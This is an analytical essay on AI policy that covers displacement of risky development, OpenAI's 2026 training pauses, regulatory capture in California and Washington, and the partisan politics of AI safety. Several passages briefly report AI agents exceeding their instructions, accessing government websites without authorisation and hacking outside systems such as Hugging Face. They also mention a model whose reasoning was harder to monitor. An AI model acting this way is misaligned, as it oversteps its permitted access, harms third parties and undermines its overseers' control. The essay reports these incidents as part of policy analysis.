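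For loss of control, k could be lower than 1 while the foreign developer remains behind. A careless company with a weaker model may be less likely to lose control of a system capable of catastrophe than a careful company with a much stronger model. That advantage shrinks as the weaker developer catches up, and the Zhipu case suggests that in some fields catching up takes only months. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders some time to prepare, but people could soon download a model with similar abilities.

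The committees' findings also give a reason to think L is low. The committees say that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, partly by using fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. If so, a rule that slowed American developers would also slow Chinese ones by leaving them less to copy. But the committees want tougher policies toward China, so they have a reason to stress copying. Chinese developers also do original work and get state support, both of which would continue regardless of American law.

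### OpenAI slows down alone

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice, a small test of what happens when a leading company slows down and its rivals don't have to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on 18 August. The pause followed a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run.

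OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its monitoring system alone used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. A rival that skipped such precautions could use that computing for training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down and that OpenAI said it wouldn't pass the cost on to customers.

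The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). It came after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

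There is little sign that OpenAI lost much ground to rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its computers. Some would-be subscribers may have gone to rivals as a result, but the safety pause didn't cause the computing shortage.

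OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. So OpenAI was still at the frontier, but we can't tell from these scores whether it would have led on both versions without the pauses.

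Even if Anthropic did gain, displacement would require it to have done more risky development because OpenAI was doing less. Nothing public shows that it hired OpenAI's staff, bought its unused computing or started larger training runs in response. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that at the end of November Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model, mainly to improve security and alignment. This is the opposite of what we would expect if development were being displaced, though Amodei didn't say that OpenAI's pauses had prompted the delay.

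The test has serious limits. The pauses lasted less than a month in total, which is too short for investors or researchers to move. OpenAI chose the timing and could have resumed early if a rival had pulled ahead, but a company can't end a legal restriction early. The most likely place for displaced work was another American company with broadly similar safety practices, so k would have been close to 1. A national law would bind those companies too, so displaced work could go only to foreign developers or people who broke the law. That might make L lower and k higher than in OpenAI's case.

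OpenAI argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become before developers have shown that their safeguards work. A company that wants its rivals to accept limits has a reason to stress this disadvantage, and OpenAI did not estimate how large it was.

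### Rules that spread and agreements between countries

One reply to the displacement argument is that rules can also spread abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when it starts in the EU. Companies that want to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product, and other governments may copy the law. If a rule reduces risky development abroad, L is negative. With L = −0.1 and k = 2, the total change in risk is −1.2Q, a larger reduction than the rule achieves at home.

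The AI Act clearly changed what OpenAI documents for Europe, but it's less clear whether it changed how the company trains models in California. OpenAI wrote a framework for models covered by the Act but kept its older safety framework separate, partly because the older one doesn't depend on the law's computing thresholds.

Another reply is that governments or companies can also limit development in the places it might move to. In a September interview, Altman called on AI companies to put competition aside and hinted at a joint safety plan (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). An agreement among competitors to slow down could face antitrust challenges (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*). Governments could remove that obstacle by permitting such agreements or imposing the limits themselves.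 OpenAI has also said it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

An agreement lowers L only if it covers the places where development would otherwise go. If 60% of development moves to developers who are twice as dangerous as those at home, the rule raises risk by 0.2Q. If an agreement halves L to 0.3, the rule lowers risk by 0.4Q instead. But the countries most willing to sign may be the ones with the most careful developers. If the developers left outside are four times as dangerous as those at home, Lk is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the rule raises risk by 0.2Q again. So for an American rule on frontier AI, China's participation matters far more than that of many countries with no frontier developers.

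## Do safety rules end up serving the AI companies?

Large AI companies could gain from either strict or weak safety rules. Strict rules might be so expensive to follow that smaller competitors give up, while weak rules might cost little but persuade the public that the government has dealt with the danger. Critics call both outcomes regulatory capture, but those worried about competition want lighter rules and those worried about false reassurance want stricter ones.

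### Stigler, and the bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep competitors out. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings four companies $25 million each. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists. In one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, on which trucks could compete.

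A rule can hurt small competitors without mentioning them. If compliance costs every company $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $10 million in revenue spends half.

Bruce Yandle, another economist, added campaigners to this theory in 1983. His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and their sincerity made the bans respectable. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the legal shops were closed for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and established AI companies to the bootleggers. It argues that public alarm about AI lets companies support rules that burden their rivals without looking greedy. Legislators who don't understand the technology then rely on the companies' experts for the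 details.

The institute thinks competition gives the companies a motive to use safety rules to shut out competitors. Five or six companies have each led at some point, with about ten more close behind, and the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023. But these figures also suggest that safety rules haven't shut competitors out so far, though there have been few rules to judge by.

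### What interviews and news reports can show

Later economists widened the theory to include industries that weaken or prevent rules. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. This definition excludes bad laws that legislators wrote unaided and good laws that companies lobbied for.

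In early 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss, as an important route of influence. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics in 10. One common form of agenda-setting was to tell policymakers that regulation would make America lose an AI arms race with China.

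Only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies weren't seeking such protection because they hadn't yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason is out of date. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September 2026 a leaked prospectus showed Anthropic planning for a valuation above $2 trillion.

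Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed and want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. They sorted companies' tactics into 27 types, such as lobbying, private meetings and playing down risks, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. In those articles, the most common argument against stricter rules was that regulation stifles innovation.

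The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the 100 articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The tactics were also hard to identify. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same tactics for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list.

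Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs, and their results can't show whether any tactic changed a law. Many of the instances wouldn't count as capture under the narrower definition, because a company can lobby without succeeding.

Interviews can reveal private dealings that never reach a newspaper. But Wei and colleagues didn't choose their experts at random, and they showed the experts a list of routes of influence before asking which mattered most. The list may have prompted some answers. Neither method can establish what a law would have contained if the companies had stayed away. That requires comparing what each company asked for with successive drafts of a bill.

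### California's two bills

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup funder Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill.

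Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made certain changes, and they made many of those changes in August. They dropped a planned state office for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The amended bill would require developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Anthropic then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

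The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it imposed strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He also warned that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener also wrote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

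| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state |
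| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the largest fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. A large developer that saved $5 million by ignoring part of its own safety plan would still profit if the state caught it and fined it once, unless it lost customers over the scandal.

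SB 1047's compliance costs would have fallen on the biggest developers, and SB 53 spares smaller ones most of the work, so neither bill fits the fear that safety rules shut out small companies. Opponents of SB 1047 argued that startups would suffer indirectly if large companies stopped releasing models for anyone to download. That could have happened, but it would have been a side effect, and Meta, the best-known American publisher of such models, was fighting to avoid it.

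There is more evidence that companies weakened the rules. Anthropic publicly asked for changes to SB 1047 and got many of them. SB 53 largely requires what the leading companies were already doing, since most had published safety plans before it passed. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this kind of law because it costs them little and holds competitors to the same standard. Such a law still has some value, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its plan.

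It is harder to show that the veto resulted from capture. Companies lobbied for it, but some academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, and Newsom may have meant what he said about model size. It is also unclear what the public lost. The annual audits might have uncovered weaknesses at OpenAI before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the auditors would mostly have checked whether OpenAI was following a plan it had written itself.

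SB 53 doesn't seem to have stopped California from going further. After that attack and similar incidents, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In the same month he signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets criteria for officially recognised organisations that check AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. California's experience therefore doesn't support the advocates' fear that a weak first law will block a stronger one, though the hacking incidents may have mattered more than SB 53.

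Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both auditing laws and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. These laws fit Yandle's theory better than SB 1047 does. OpenAI can easily afford audits, and registered auditors will be protected from outside competition. Licensed occupations were another of Stigler's examples. But a register may also keep out incompetent auditors, so the law isn't necessarily bad just because it benefits registered ones.

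### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised it before.

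Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it. On the same day, he promised not to support "guardrails" on AI. David Sacks, one of his advisers, presented the agreement as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports. People who fear empty reassurance would expect Sacks's reaction. A week earlier, three-quarters of Americans polled had said that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent major damage, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

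The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some:

- by 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

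These dates make the accord easier to test than most voluntary promises, because outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. All six companies could meet every deadline before any auditor had finished examining a single model. A better test will be whether the auditors can choose what to examine and publish what they find, and whether a company holds back a profitable model because of their findings.

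Who the auditors answer to also matters. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants them to report to a federal agency instead of company leaders. The R Street Institute prefers private oversight and expects market pressure to keep it honest, since an organisation that vouched for unsafe models would lose credibility and customers. It gives credit-rating agencies as an example. But before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later failed, and the banks selling the investments paid for the ratings.

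The accord probably hasn't replaced a federal law so far. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes one and Congress was already at an impasse. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress did that for every developer, an audit that is a trivial expense for Google could be a serious one for a startup. The law could then require little of large companies and still shut out small ones.

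### Would companies have shaped the rules anyway?

Safety advocates can be blamed for capture only if companies would have had less influence without them. Companies had plenty of other reasons to lobby. Many of the most common tactics that Birhane and colleagues found involved breaking or stretching existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, which have little to do with fears of catastrophe. Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and AI companies now also spend heavily on election campaigns.

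Most large companies fought California's SB 1047 alongside the startup investors, though they should have welcomed it if they were using safety campaigners to get rid of competitors. The best evidence for the bootlegger theory is that in May 2023, when OpenAI had the strongest AI model, Sam Altman urged the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful ones. But Altman also wanted to exempt smaller developers, and Congress never created the agency. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year, which fits Wei and colleagues' point that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

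Advocates and safety researchers have probably done more to help companies regulate themselves. In 2023 the evaluators who later formed METR promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a company states which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first one. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that such policies were setting the agenda for regulation, and SB 53 later required large developers to publish similar plans. Without this work, companies would have had a less convincing alternative to regulation, but legislators would also have had less to build on and might have passed nothing.

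OpenAI went further in June 2026, when it published a complete plan for federal regulation one day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The plan would write recent and pending state laws into a federal one. Those laws exist partly because advocates campaigned for them, so OpenAI is now working from an agenda it didn't set alone. If Congress adopts the plan, it will matter whether the federal law adds anything to the state laws and whether it stops states from passing stricter ones.

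The evidence so far suggests that advocates got weaker rules than they wanted, but not that their work backfired. There is no clear case in California or Washington of weak rules displacing stronger ones that would otherwise have passed.

### Who pays for safety research

Technical research has a similar problem, because AI companies employ many of the people who do it and control access to the most capable models. Nobody seems to have measured how this affects AI safety research in particular, but there is some evidence about AI research in general. Experts told Wei and colleagues that academics depend on companies for money and computing power, which pulls them toward questions the companies find useful. A company can influence research without changing anyone's mind, by finding researchers who already agree with it and giving them funding, advisory posts or professorships.

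Even critics of the industry have ties to it. One of the experts recalled being at FAccT, a conference on the social effects of AI, with a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. The expert asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. The paper Birhane and colleagues presented at FAccT in 2026 names large technology companies among the conference's major sponsors.

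Companies can also decide which results to publish, so readers can get the wrong overall impression even if every published study is accurate. Suppose a company runs 20 honest safety studies and half find a serious problem. If it publishes all 10 reassuring studies but only 2 of the worrying ones, readers will see problems in 2 of 12 studies, or 17%, instead of 50%.

AI companies publish some unwelcome findings, such as OpenAI's report that its newer model's reasoning was harder to monitor, but they keep others internal. In September 2026, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball notes that the newspaper's evidence included company emails its reporters had seen.

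## Has AI safety become a party issue in the United States?

The best-known American laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, come from states that Democrats govern. Some advocates fear partisan coding, in which people take sides on a topic out of party loyalty. The forum post *The current AI strategic landscape* warns that advocates will be in "a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a left-right issue, which it calls almost inevitable.

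### How an issue becomes partisan

Most people have little time to study policy, so they take cues from politicians they trust. When one party's leaders back a policy and the other's attack it, voters tend to adopt their own side's position. In time the position becomes a sign of loyalty, and new evidence changes few minds because anyone who gives it up risks seeming disloyal to friends and colleagues.

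In 2013 the political scientists James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus tested part of this process. They gave people strong or weak arguments for and against a policy and varied what people heard about the parties. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which reuses the design, lists three versions: people heard nothing about the parties, heard that the parties were not polarised, or heard that they were. People who heard that the parties were far apart followed their own party even if it had the weaker argument, and they felt more confident in their opinions.

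Climate change became a party issue in the United States. In the late 1990s Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup similar answers about whether global warming had begun, and a decade later they were more than 30 points apart. The post on the strategic landscape describes a similar contest forming over AI, with the public and experts on one side and companies and government on the other. Its author, who has campaigned on climate, expects progress to be slow at best.

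Advocacy for AI safety could backfire by losing votes if the issue becomes tied to one party. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they might end up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so on those figures Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. They would have little chance of getting those votes if opposition to AI rules became a test of Republican loyalty.

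On the other hand, a party that treats an issue as its own may work harder on it. Suppose a cross-party campaign has a 30% chance of passing a law in any Congress, while a partisan campaign has a 60% chance when its party governs and none when it doesn't. If the party governs half the time, both campaigns succeed 30% of the time on average. But the partisan law is more vulnerable, because the other party has a reason to repeal it.

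### From Biden's order to Trump's task force

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. It also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, which made it easier for opponents to portray the order as a left-wing programme. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order and complained of its "Radical Leftwing Ideas".

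President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders the same day, so he might have repealed this one even if nobody had connected AI safety with the left.

Members of the new administration also attacked the people giving the warnings, whom critics call "doomers". In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulations that suited it. Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* described senior officials watching where safety groups got their money and readily dismissing advice that they could link to the field's major funders.

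Republicans disagreed among themselves about state laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill, with only Republican votes, that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. According to Leicht, popular opposition reached senators through Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee. A purely Democratic cause could not have won that vote in a Republican Senate. But the ban would also have blocked state laws protecting children and musicians, and many senators may have cared more about those protections than about catastrophes. After the ban failed, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

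Trump's position moved quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Two weeks later, at the signing of the White House Accord, he ruled out guardrails, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the task force, at its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models. The task force also asked Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

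In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". By then, a Republican could cite Trump either for or against regulating AI. That makes it harder for a party line to form, because voters who follow a leader's position need it to be fairly consistent.

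### What voters in each party want

Two Pew Research Center publications show how opinion has changed: *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) and *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. In both, independents who lean toward a party count as its supporters. The last two rows of the table come from polls taken shortly before the election and reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026).

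| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2023 | 46% | 59% |
| | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% |
| | February 2026 | 74% | 61% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% |
| | February 2026 | 65% | 53% |
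| AI is developing too quickly | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| Want more regulation of AI | October 2026 | 74% | 61% |

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the difference had disappeared, because Republicans had become less worried and Democrats more worried.

The biggest reversal was in confidence in the government. In 2024, with Biden in office, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to lack confidence in it. By 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were 13 points more likely to lack it. A Democrat whose opinions about AI hadn't changed could still give a different answer in 2026 because someone else was now in charge of regulating it. Opinion of companies moved the same way, but less than half as far.

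Most Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, though the 22-point difference between the parties on this question looks like the start of a split. The question differed from Pew's, so the two sets of figures don't form a trend. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) also reports that Republicans cared more about competing with China and Democrats more about the environment. The interviews took place about two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remark, so many Republicans hadn't adopted his view, though some may have changed their minds because of it.

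Neither party has a clear lead on the issue. In the same poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for Democrats.

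If a party split develops, it may be over China. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). A Republican could therefore agree with advocates about the danger and still reject a slowdown.

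### Allies from both parties

Members of Congress from both parties have worked on AI bills together. John Thune, the Republican Senate leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly preparing a bill (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee that handles much technology policy, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

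*What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) presents the left-wing senator and the right-wing strategist as an example of the odd alliances AI has produced. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports support from voters of both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers.

These alliances are weaker evidence than the 99 votes of 2025, because a politician can sponsor a bill that never comes to a vote. They also haven't removed suspicion between the parties. Before the election, some Democrats feared that Republicans would force through a bill of their choosing in the last weeks of the old Congress. Hashim and Irwin named Obernolte and Trahan's bill as one possibility. After the election, Trahan wrote an essay headed "Democrats are ready to write them", meaning rules for AI. The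 same series included an essay by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on how Republicans could help America win the AI race safely.

### The money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $72.3 million, according to Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, which uses federal filings up to 6 November. The Leading the Future network, which wants light regulation and a single federal law to override state laws, spent $27.9 million, while groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a higher total of $79 million across 68 seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The two counts may cover different groups.

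Leading the Future's largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff protested.

The groups on the other side disagree about whether AI should become a party issue. Public First, which Anthropic backs, believes both parties have to take responsibility for AI safety, and has separate arms to support Democrats and Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit but said the money couldn't go toward elections. Gage calls a second camp "AI populists". It includes Guardrails Alliance, with money from tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. This camp wants to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry, which is close to what other advocates call partisan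 coding.

The largest fight took place within the Democratic Party, in the June primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million in support. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so Bores's defeat did not give the industry's supporters an opponent of regulation.

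In the general election, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. It entered three and backed the Republican in each, and all three lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the same pattern across AI and cryptocurrency groups, whose candidates won safe seats while most of the groups' spending in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

Gage lists nine candidates backed by Public First, the safety group. All four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. In one Florida district, the industry group, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat the Republican backed by Public First, Scott Singer. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Moran, who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act. Neither network treated party as a reliable guide to a politician's views on AI.

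### What the results say about voters

All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, but they might have lost without AI money. The 11 targets were only ten different candidates, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. If each Republican had a 90% chance of losing without AI money, all nine would lose about 39% of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The true figure would be higher, since a national swing hurts all of a party's candidates at once. The tenth target, Jimmy Gomez, was a Democrat facing a democratic socialist in Los Angeles.

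Voters' own accounts also leave it unclear how much AI affected their votes. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But people can easily agree that something mattered when a pollster names it, and the question didn't separate AI from data centres. When Navigator Research asked people in October to choose the five most important issues for the president and Congress, 21% included AI. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

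Hashim concluded that AI hadn't decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributed the Democratic victories to anxiety about AI and technology. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) offers a third reading, that AI affected votes through other issues, such as the economy and anger at corruption. Researchers could test these readings by comparing the Republicans whom the safety and populist groups attacked with similar Republicans they left alone.

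The clearest result was on data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres also helped shape key congressional races. But a person can oppose a data centre because of electricity bills without ever thinking about losing control of AI.

The Democratic victory probably increases the risk that AI safety will be seen as a party issue. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. If Democrats pass a strong bill and Trump vetoes it, voters will get the clear partisan signal that has been missing. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported won't be in Congress to weaken that signal. Hashim also expects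 Leading the Future to return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan.

Divisions among Democrats over AI could limit the damage, because a divided party sends a weaker signal. Irwin and colleagues expect such divisions because many different kinds of Democrat won. The damage could also be smaller if Republicans decide that defending AI companies loses them elections.

### Leicht's case against a mass movement

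Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that building a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good, although many advocates hope public pressure will succeed where expert advice has failed.

Leicht argues that people join movements around simple demands and resent leaders who change them, but useful AI rules keep changing with the technology. A movement formed around pausing at GPT-4's level would now have an unworkable demand. Members also couldn't tell whether they were winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and use the count to decide when to move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht therefore expects the movement to become dominated by other concerns that bring people in, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies.

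A movement could also weaken support that already exists. Lawmakers pay attention to spontaneous complaints because they take them as a sign of what many other voters think. If they learn that safety funders organised some of the complaints, they may discount the genuine ones too. Leicht thinks the 2025 vote on state laws could have gone differently if supporters of the ban had been able to point to such funding. He says they couldn't because the campaign group PauseAI had contributed so little compared with Bannon's side.

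Expert advocates would suffer too, because most people know little about AI safety and a badly judged protest could define the whole field for them. Opponents would use the protest against researchers and policy groups that had no part in it. Leicht prefers small organisations that speak for particular groups, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material.

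Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes the other side, arguing that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes recruiting in town halls, unions and churches, and in movements with overlapping goals, such as No Kings, which organises protests against Trump. Churches and town halls could bring in people from both parties. An alliance with No Kings would bring in many people, but it would also make AI safety look like part of the opposition to a Republican president.

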